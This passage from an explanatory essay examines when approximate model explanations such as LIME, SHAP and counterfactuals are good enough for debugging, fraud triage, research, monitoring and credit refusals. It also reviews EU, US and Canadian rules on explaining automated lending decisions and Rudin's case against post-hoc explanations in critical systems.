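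Suppose seeing an attribution raises officers' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the black box is right and lowers it by 10 points when it is wrong. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that Bansal and colleagues found in two of their three tasks. If the black box is right about 95% of applicants, the overall effect is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4 points

If it is right about only 70% of uncovered applicants, the effect on their cases is

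0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 10 = −1.6 points

The attributions do more harm than good when the black box's accuracy is below about 83%. A lender could therefore find a benefit when testing them on all its applicants, but make decisions worse by using them only on the cases its rules do not cover, where the black box may be less accurate.

Attributions could still help where the officer has information that the model lacks. If SHAP attributes a refusal mainly to a missed payment, and the officer knows that the bank recorded that payment wrongly, the officer can use the explanation to find the error. This is similar to the book reviews, where people could recognise the AI's mistakes for themselves. Attributions are less likely to help when the officer also finds the case difficult.

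Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing warnings about unusual inputs separately, before the narrative. A hybrid model can also show the officer that no rule applied, but this is not enough as a warning, since many cases that no rule covers are ordinary.

A lender could test whether attributions help its officers by using past loans that its interpretable model doesn't cover and whose outcomes it knows. Every officer would see the black box's prediction and confidence, and a randomly chosen group would also see an attribution. The lender should report the officers' accuracy separately for cases the black box got right and cases it got wrong, because a single average could hide over-reliance.

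## Where is an imperfect explanation good enough?

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it saves readers time and they catch most of its errors before acting on them. The same wrong explanation can waste a few minutes for the toy lender's engineer and two years for a refused applicant, so whether it is good enough depends on what the reader does with it.

### A test based on the reader's next step

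Suppose an explanation is wrong with probability p. When it is right, it saves the reader V hours. Checking it takes c hours, the check misses an error with probability m, and acting on a missed error costs H hours. The explanation is worth using if

(1 − p) × V > c + p × m × H

Suppose an engineer uses LIME to look for a fault in a model. In this invented example, LIME identifies the wrong feature 30% of the time, and a correct answer saves her 2 hours. Checking each answer takes 0.1 hours and misses 5% of the errors, and each missed error wastes 10 hours. On average, LIME saves her 1.4 hours per answer, while checks and missed errors take 0.25 hours. If she skips the check, errors waste an average of 3 hours per answer, and she would do better without LIME.

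An approximate explanation is therefore tolerable under four conditions:

1. It only suggests where to look, so the next step is an investigation and not a decision.
2. The reader can check the suggestion by other means.
3. A missed error is cheap or reversible.
4. The reader knows that the explanation is approximate, and so bothers to check.

A quick, reliable check can make up for an explainer that is often wrong. But if a missed error could kill someone, H is so large that even a small m may be unacceptable. This is one reason safety certification requires more.

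### How the conditions fail

An explanation that suggests where to look also draws attention away from everything else. A busy reader may examine only the top three features and, in effect, treat the others as unimportant because the explanation ranked them lower.

A check on an explanation may have the same flaw as the explanation itself. One of the data scientists that Kaur and colleagues studied confirmed a SHAP plot with a statistical test run on the same corrupted data. Measuring accuracy on held-out data can fail as a check in the same way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so a model that relies on them keeps scoring well.

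An error can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time. A bank can unblock a genuine payment as soon as the customer complains, but by the time a victim notices a missed fraud, the money may be gone.

Readers often aren't told that an explanation is approximate. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, suggests that an insurer could use SHAP to tell a customer, "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)". A footnote warns insurers that such tools have technical limitations, but the suggested wording includes neither a warning for the customer nor the comparison behind the percentage. For the refused applicant in the toy example, changing the background data used for comparison can cut the missed payment's share from 56% to 9%.

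### Four uses

| Use | Who reads the explanation | What they do next | What a wrong one costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a classifier | Developer | Tests the suspected cue, then retrains the model | Wasted hours, or a faulty model in service |
| Ordering fraud alerts | Investigator | Chooses which alerts to open and what to look at first | A wasted enquiry, or a fraud that nobody examines |
| Forming scientific hypotheses | Researcher | Runs an experiment | A failed experiment, or a real cause that nobody tests |
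| Monitoring a deployed model | Engineer | Inspects the incoming data | A wasted search, or weeks of bad decisions |

The second harm in each row is usually greater, and it occurs when the explanation leaves something out. Checking what an explanation suggests will catch false leads but not omissions, so readers need a way to find problems without starting from the explanation.

### Debugging: the husky and the hospital tag

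The best-known success is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with it.

| | Before seeing LIME | After seeing LIME |
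|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The cue was also easy to see, and nearly half of the students had thought of it unaided.

Another of their experiments is closer to real debugging. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects, because it had learned from things like message headers. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Choosing by accuracy on the posts would have meant picking the worse classifier, but online workers who saw explanations were good at picking the better one. Other workers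 used LIME to choose words to delete from the worse classifier. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes of work for each final classifier, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. The workers never saw the websites, so accuracy on them was an independent check.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody suspects the cue. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that the models had learned the cue, they added it to other images and checked that the prediction usually switched to that class.

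The attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but on images without it, they gave no clear sign that the model relied on tags. They also tended to highlight the tag when explaining models that ignored it. They did not reliably reveal the blur.

In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model. Among people who had no warning about misleading cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance, brought the median down to 2.

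These results are only indirect evidence about LIME and SHAP, because all four attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues compared use a neural network's gradients. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues after all and proposed a way to compare explainers of every type on that task.

In a newer study, *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three arrangements. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it gave no clue to the answer. In the third, no training picture had a watermark. The researchers then used five methods, including a version of SHAP called Gradient SHAP, to explain predictions for pictures with and without the watermark.

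Watermarked areas typically got about twice the importance of an average area, however the network had been trained. Whether a picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two arrangements, whether the watermark had been a useful clue accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation.

Some of that importance may have been justified. The networks trained without watermarks were less accurate on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But the explanations also highlighted the watermark for the networks from the second arrangement, which were about equally accurate with and without it. A developer who saw a highlighted watermark therefore couldn't conclude that the network had learned to use it.

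Looking for patterns across many explanations may work better than reading them one at a time. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested such a system on sound classifiers. The classifiers had learned four of the five misleading sounds the researchers planted. The system described three of them clearly and the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms. But the planted cues were distinct events, and a real one might be subtler.

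Debugging meets the four conditions if the developer treats a highlighted cue as a guess and tests it, for example by adding snow to a photograph of a husky. To find cues that the explanations miss, she needs data from another source, like the religious websites, or a close look at the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how an explanation can miss a cue. It trains a classifier to rely on an artificial patch, then explains one of the classifier's mistakes on an image without the patch. The explanation can't point to the patch because the image doesn't contain it.

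Tables are easier in one respect, since every input has a named column and none is invisible the way a blur is. But a developer can still read a column's name without realising that the column stands in for something else.

### Ordering fraud alerts

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) tested several models on 118,108 card payments, of which 4,133 were fraudulent. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, caught 39.5% of the frauds, and 60.9% of its alerts were correct. It therefore raised about 2,700 alerts, roughly 1,050 of them false, and missed about 2,500 frauds.

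The model's score can rank the alerts, and an attribution helps the investigator decide what to look at first in each one, such as an unusual amount or a burst of payments from one card. She can then check the account's history or call the customer, so a false lead wastes little of her time. The conditions are no longer met if she closes an alert because its attribution looks innocent, since nobody will review that decision. The explanations can't help with the 2,500 missed frauds, because nobody reads an explanation for a payment that raised no alert. A bank can estimate how much fraud it misses by having investigators examine a random sample of unflagged payments and low-priority alerts.

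How much to trust the attributions depends on the model. Uddin and Aziz measured how consistently SHAP ranked the features across 30 random samples, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The rankings scored 0.99 for XGBoost but only 0.50 for a neural network that reads payments in sequence. SHAP's top five features for that network did hardly better than random ones in tests of faithfulness.

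A third model, which links payments made with the same card or in similar circumstances, scored a perfect 1.00. But SHAP explained only the last part of that network, which takes in numbers produced by the earlier parts. An investigator could do little with an explanation based on those numbers, however stable it was.

Few developers seem to run such tests. Uddin and Aziz cite a review which found that more than 80% of studies of explainable fraud detection treated accurate predictions as evidence of good explanations.

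### Forming scientific hypotheses

A researcher can tolerate many wrong suggestions if each one wastes only an experiment. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 genes affect how patients respond to a drug, as in the leukaemia simulation described earlier, and that a laboratory can test 50. Genes picked at random would include about two of the 40. If a SHAP ranking is right about only one gene in five, its top 50 would include ten. The 40 failed tests are acceptable because random selection would have led to about 48.

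Researchers still have to run the experiment, though. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a black box that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications, because it did not account for the intensive care that such patients usually get. A faithful attribution would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This is useful as a hypothesis, because it leads a researcher to ask why and discover the effect of treatment, but a hospital that took it as a conclusion might endanger these patients by giving them less care.

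Checking is harder when the researcher can't run an experiment. A second dataset from the same hospitals may contain the same pattern of treatment and appear to confirm the mistake. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn against using SHAP to compare patients from different subgroups, and note that explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. A hypothesis about why one group fares worse than another therefore needs independent evidence before anyone commits much time or money to it.

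Omissions are harder to deal with, because the laboratory may never test a gene with a low attribution. It could reserve a few of its 50 tests for genes lower on the list, which would also give it an estimate of how often the ranking misses a relevant gene.

### Monitoring a deployed model

A model can get worse after deployment because its inputs change or because the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Both are forms of drift, but attributions are much more useful for the first.

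Suppose a software fault makes the toy lender record everyone's utilisation as low. The average score falls from 0.35 to 0.20. If the engineer keeps the original background data, utilisation's average SHAP value falls from 0 to −0.15, while the average for missed payments stays at 0. So she checks the utilisation column, which takes a minute, and finds only zeros.

She needs to keep the old background for this to work. If she replaces it with this month's applicants, everyone in it has low utilisation too, so utilisation gets an attribution of zero for every applicant. The average is then the same as before the fault.

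The engineer would have noticed the problem first from simpler signals. The rule's coverage doubles from 25% to 50%, because everyone without a missed payment now appears to qualify, and refusals stop altogether. A partly interpretable model shows the change in coverage with no extra work. SHAP then helps the engineer narrow the search for the cause.

Suppose instead that a recession doubles the default rate among people with a missed payment and low utilisation. The model still gives them a score of 0.30, and their attributions stay the same because SHAP describes the model, which hasn't changed. The problem will show up only in repayment records, which arrive months later. An engineer who takes steady attributions as a sign that the model is still accurate will miss this kind of drift.

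### How financial supervisors grade the requirement

Financial supervisors also let the standard of explanation depend on the use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argue that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". They list several limits of LIME, SHAP and similar methods, including inaccuracy, instability and the lack of an accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

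They propose that firms should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. For critical activities, regulators could require either a readable model or sufficiently informative explanations. A model that falls somewhat short could get a waiver only if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The firm would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

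They are stricter about models that calculate regulatory capital, the cushion against losses that banks must hold. A model that underestimates risk would let a bank hold too little capital. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a higher floor under the risk weights these models can produce, which would limit the damage from a model's mistake even if nobody understood it.

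These non-binding suggestions to regulators draw on the insurance guidance, which tells supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system can materially affect customers or an insurer's solvency. IAIS accepts that insurers could make using a complex model conditional on tools such as SHAP or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, insurers "could instead consider alternative simpler models". IAIS is firmer that an unreliable system should fail safely or hand over to a person in unfamiliar conditions.

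The United States has moved towards lighter guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It recommends more rigorous oversight for models that matter more to the bank, judged by their purpose and how much business depends on them. It mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models among the practical ways to check that a model's design is sound.

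Banks do not have to follow this guidance, and ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Uddin and Aziz claim that a fraud model is "not deployable" unless it can explain its alerts. Their claim is based partly on the 2011 guidance and is hard to reconcile with the new guidance.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a language model that turns SHAP values into letters. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents. The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or financial theory behind them. It might therefore cover the black box in a partly interpretable model but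 not a simple handwritten rule. Rules that an algorithm learned from data would probably count as part of the model.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes a more detailed approach in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects institutions to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers who did not develop the model then assess whether it is explainable enough for its intended use. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards to compensate or if those responsible justify using it anyway. It must also monitor the model for drift and plan for its failure.

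### Does grading let firms settle for weak explanations?

A firm that grades its own models has a reason to grade them low, because a low grade means fewer reviews and less demanding standards. The wording of the guidance allows this. An insurer can "consider" a simpler model and decide against it, and a Canadian bank can justify a weakness instead of fixing it. A firm could also produce a SHAP chart for each model, never test whether the charts are faithful, and treat the requirement as met.

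Defenders of grading reply that strict rules for everyone would do more harm. The GFIA's *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), a statement from the global insurers' federation, warns that overly prescriptive guidance could soon become obsolete and hold the industry back. Insurers have an obvious interest in saying so, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write for regulators, agree that banning hard-to-explain models could deprive firms of better ways to manage risk. They add that existing guidelines tend to count complexity towards a model's risk, so an opaque model in an important role should get a high risk grade and closer scrutiny.

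A single strict standard would also waste effort. An engineer who uses SHAP to find a broken data feed doesn't need as good an explanation as a capital model requires, and demanding one might lead her to stop using SHAP.

The reply is convincing only if someone independent can overturn the firm's grade. OSFI allows for this by letting its reviewers challenge a model's risk rating. The Federal Reserve recommends challenge by objective experts, but only as good practice.

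A model's risk grade can also reflect the bank's losses but overlook its customers'. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and suggests portfolio size as one measure of exposure. If a large bank wrongly refuses a few hundred applicants for a small loan product, the effect on the bank might be negligible even though the applicants are badly affected. OSFI includes the effect on customers in its rating factors, which makes this oversight less likely. Refused applicants may also have rights under other laws, whatever grade the bank gives its model.

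The safeguards also need testing. Several of these documents propose human oversight to compensate for weak explanations, but in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made worse diagnoses when a biased model advised them, even when they could see its explanations. To check a score or its attribution, a reviewer needs another source of information, such as a call to the applicant's previous lender.

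## What must a refused applicant be told, and can an attribution supply it?

A refused applicant has a legal right to an explanation in both the European Union and the United States, regardless of how the lender grades its own model. Under European law, the explanation is mainly a means of challenging the decision. US law requires the lender to state its reasons, but little more.

### European law

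In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

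In case C-203/22 (27 February 2025, available on BAILII), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in plain language, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

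The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested what might be enough. According to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not discuss LIME or SHAP. A company that regards some of the information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

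These GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court read this broadly, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

For consumer loans, the protections in a newer law do not depend on how much a person was involved in the decision. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses any automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can demand human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and mention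 the automated processing, the right to a human assessment, and the procedure for contesting the decision.

The toy lender would probably break this directive however well it explained its decisions, because it looks only at credit history. Article 18 requires lenders to consider income and expenses, and forbids them to rely exclusively on credit history.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that AI used to evaluate people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so refused borrowers will mostly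 rely on the GDPR and the directive.

It is also unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming that every deadline moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its August 2026 date. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until they apply.

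### US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the lender's specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low or that they did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

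SHAP can produce a short list of factors, which is the form this duty calls for. But the lender still has to choose whom to compare the refused applicant with. Under the commentary, a lender with a points-based scoring system may use either all applicants or those who only just passed. For the toy applicant, SHAP gives the missed payment as the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, but high utilisation alone when it is with those who only just passed, because they have all missed a payment too. A lender that used only the second comparison would leave out the missed payment, even though it would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed one.

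The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It added that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on a sample form if that was not the real one.

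Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### Three things an applicant may want to know

A refused applicant may want to know why the lender refused, what to change before applying again, or whether the decision was wrong. Researchers call help with what to change "recourse" and the ability to challenge a decision "contestability". An explanation that meets one of these needs may not meet another.

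Suppose the toy lender adds the rule "decline if A = 1 and B = 1". It can then give the applicant the rule, a SHAP list or a counterfactual.

| Explanation | Why was I refused? | What should I change? | Was it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We decline anyone with a missed payment and high utilisation" | Exact | Partial | Shows both facts used |
| "Missed payment +0.25, high utilisation +0.20, short history 0" | Correct for a stated comparison | Misleading | Shows both facts used |
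| "With low utilisation, we would have approved you" | Partial | Exact, if nothing else changes | Shows one fact used |

The rule shows the applicant how to avoid this refusal, but not whether the loan would then be approved. With low utilisation, the case would go to the black box, which can refuse applications for other reasons. It would give this applicant a score of 0.30 and approve the loan.

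The SHAP list suggests that the applicant must fix both problems, when fixing either would be enough. An applicant who knows the score and threshold might subtract 0.25 for the missed payment from 0.80, get 0.55, and conclude that a clean payment record would not be enough to get below 0.50. Subtracting 0.20 for utilisation gives 0.60, which also looks too high. The mistake matters because a missed payment may stay on the applicant's record for years, while utilisation can fall within months.

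Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant would notice the error in the rule or the SHAP list, because both mention the missed payment. Even an approximate list can reveal a false fact. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model, which is true when the dispute is about the numbers in the explanation. The counterfactual about utilisation would not reveal the error, and the applicant might spend months paying down a credit card to make up for someone else's missed payment. The lender could prevent this most easily by showing applicants the data it holds on them.

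*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a 2022 study by the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, tested whether explanation tools can find the reasons for real credit models' decisions. It covered open-source tools and tools from seven companies, on models ranging from simple to complex. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a refusal, even for complex models. No tool was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how carefully people chose and used the tool. These findings support using a well-tested tool to select reasons for a US notice, but they give weaker support for using the same list as advice or as grounds for a challenge.

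### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations are poor grounds for challenging a decision, even when they expose something absurd. They trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset and found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower.

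When a lender approves one of two almost identical people and refuses the other, the conflict doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. The lender should surely treat them alike, so at least one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, a single number x is a person's true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to approve anyone above 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates the probability as 2x for people below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else.

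| True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

The person at 0.20 could point out that the lender approves someone almost identical at 0.26. The lender should reply that approving the other person was a mistake. LIME does no better. In a small enough neighbourhood, it finds a slope of −2 at both 0.60 and 0.80. This correctly shows that the model gets the direction wrong, but not that the lender is right about the person at 0.60 and wrong about the person at 0.80.

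Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about anchors, the rules that nearly guarantee a model's output. An anchor might show that the model refuses anyone with a long loan and a weak current account, while the applicant believes that good savings should be enough for approval. If the applicant is right, the model is wrong about people who meet both the anchor's conditions and the applicant's. This argument is less convincing than the other two because an applicant who meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval has been wrongly refused, and doesn't need an anchor to prove it. The person in their counterexample does not meet that condition.

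They think Shapley values are even weaker, including in a version that compares the applicant with counterfactual cases. These values depend heavily on the model's outputs for cases very different from the applicant's, so they cannot reliably reveal even an error in how the model treats similar cases.

Errors look especially easy to find in the German example because the tree was 68% accurate, while a lender that approved everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. A better model would probably produce fewer absurd explanations, but the logical point would still apply to those that remained.

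### Better grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards.

First, equally good models can give the same applicant different decisions. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting point. If 70 models refuse the applicant and 30 approve, either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about this person, so at least 30% of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this split to applicants.

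However, the 30% describes the lender's way of producing models, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the applicant has no complaint about the outcome, however many other models would have wrongly approved the application. A split vote is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

An applicant can challenge a refusal much more directly by showing that the data are wrong. If the applicant in the toy example proves that the missed payment was someone else's, the lender can change A to 0 and run the model again. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, and the lender should approve the loan. To refuse anyway, the lender would have to doubt the model it used for the first refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend showing applicants their data and letting them test a limited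 number of alternative inputs.

Their remaining ground is relevant evidence that the model never considered. The toy applicant might have missed the payment because the bank's own system failed that day. The data would be correct, and the model might be the best possible with those three facts, but the decision could still be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Their proof treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad, which fits a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay. A stricter lender might make more mistakes in total after learning more, but those mistakes would cost it less on average.

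In practice, the lender has no model that can evaluate an unexpected document, so the applicant has to persuade a person. Article 18 allows for this by giving consumers the right to express their view and ask for a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. Their case is strongest for data errors. In C-203/22, the Court confirmed that, apart from the right to an explanation, people have a right of access to their data so that they can check it. A right to the votes of 100 retrained models is much more speculative. Lenders would object to the cost and to revealing how their models work. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that perhaps a lender that cannot support a challenge should not automate the decision.

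### In defence of counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularized counterfactual explanations, argued in 2017 that these explanations could help people contest decisions as well as change their circumstances. Huang and Grote (2026) defend part of that claim in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

They set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, counting evidence as support for a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, even if it would not justify reversing the decision. An absurd counterfactual might meet that standard. But for most people, most models get some similar case wrong, so nearly everyone could qualify. This makes little difference for consumer loans in the EU, because Article 18 lets consumers request a review without evidence, though they need evidence to persuade the reviewer.

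Counterfactuals are most powerful when they change a factor the decision-maker is not allowed to use. A job applicant who learns "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" has strong grounds for a challenge, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their argument doesn't count against this use.

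The right counterfactual can be hard to find. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination, and there are 1,023 for ten protected characteristics with one alternative each. The company also has a reason to choose a harmless explanation, such as "with a PhD, you would have got the job", which may be true but gives the applicant nothing to contest.

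A counterfactual can also show people what evidence to look for. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan man whom a model predicts to be at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is generally sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that his diagnosis is relevant, and the diagnosis is the kind of neglected evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind.

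Huang and Grote agree that letting people check their records is a better way to deal with data errors. They also want people to be able to try several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Attempts have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker costs money, but many applicants wouldn't know which questions to ask without one.

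The two papers therefore disagree about how much a single counterfactual is worth, but both recommend letting applicants query the model. The toy applicant would need only three attempts, one for each fact. With dozens of facts, choosing the attempts would be much harder, and a SHAP list might help an applicant decide what to try first.

### Exact reasons for some and approximate reasons for others

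A lender with a partly interpretable model would naturally give a rule to applicants covered by one and an attribution to the rest. Neither EU nor US law requires every explanation to take the same form, but both set a minimum for everyone who is refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not accept complexity as an excuse, so a lender can't use the lack of an applicable rule to justify giving an applicant less than that minimum. This also rules out the approach Frost and colleagues would prefer, which is to leave refusals unexplained when no rule covers them.

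The original toy lender's only rule approves people, so only approved applicants get exact reasons and everyone refused gets an approximation. Overall coverage is 25%, but coverage of refusals is zero, which the extra refusal rule would raise to 100%. Lenders should measure coverage separately for refusals. They could also use the kind of list that Frost and colleagues propose for this purpose, in which every rule leads to refusal.

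With real data, the rules would probably still not cover some refusals. Withholding rules from the applicants who could have them, for the sake of equality, would be a mistake because it would help nobody. A difference between individuals also seems tolerable if it arises only because some cases are more complicated.

A gap in coverage is harder to defend if it follows group lines. If a lender's system had gaps as extreme as some that Jabbar Zare and colleagues found, applicants in one group would mostly learn exactly why they had been refused, while those in the other would receive lists of attributions, which are easier to misread and harder to plan around. The second group could be worse off even if the lender's decisions were equally accurate for both. The lender should therefore limit the gap during training, as Jabbar Zare and colleagues did.

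A lender can reduce the remaining unfairness by giving every refused applicant the same exact information, whether or not a rule applied:

- the personal data it used
- the score and threshold, or the rule that decided the case
- at least one change that would have reversed the decision, confirmed by running the whole system
- a way to correct the data, test other inputs and submit new evidence to a person who can overturn the decision

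None of this requires an attribution. A US lender would still need to select its principal reasons, and SHAP could help if the lender checked the results against the model. Applicants whom no rule covers would still not be given a condition that leads to refusal for everyone who meets it, because only a rule can provide one.

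## Why do critical systems require more than an approximate explanation?

A critical system is one whose errors can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or major damage. The harm may come before anyone has time to review the decision, whereas a refused borrower can ask for a review or apply elsewhere. Rudin argues that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations in critical systems. Some doctors and philosophers agree that these explanations are unreliable but conclude that thorough testing matters more than understanding how the model works.

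### Rudin's argument

Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would do the same job, so nobody would need the black box.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
3. Someone reading an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.
4. That person therefore can't rely on the explanation, or trust the black box because of it.

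Rudin's example is an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. In a partly interpretable model, only the uncovered cases need such an explanation. If the rules cover 70% of cases and the explainer misdescribes 10% of the rest, the share of all decisions that come with a wrong account is

0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

That is 3,000 wrong explanations in every 100,000 decisions, compared with 10,000 if there were no rules. But nothing distinguishes the 3,000 from the correct explanations, so finding them would mean checking all 30,000. A patient whose case no rule covers still has a 10% chance of receiving a wrong explanation. If the black box also gets 20% of uncovered cases wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, 600 people receive both a wrong decision and a wrong explanation. Accurate explanations might have exposed some of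 those wrong decisions.

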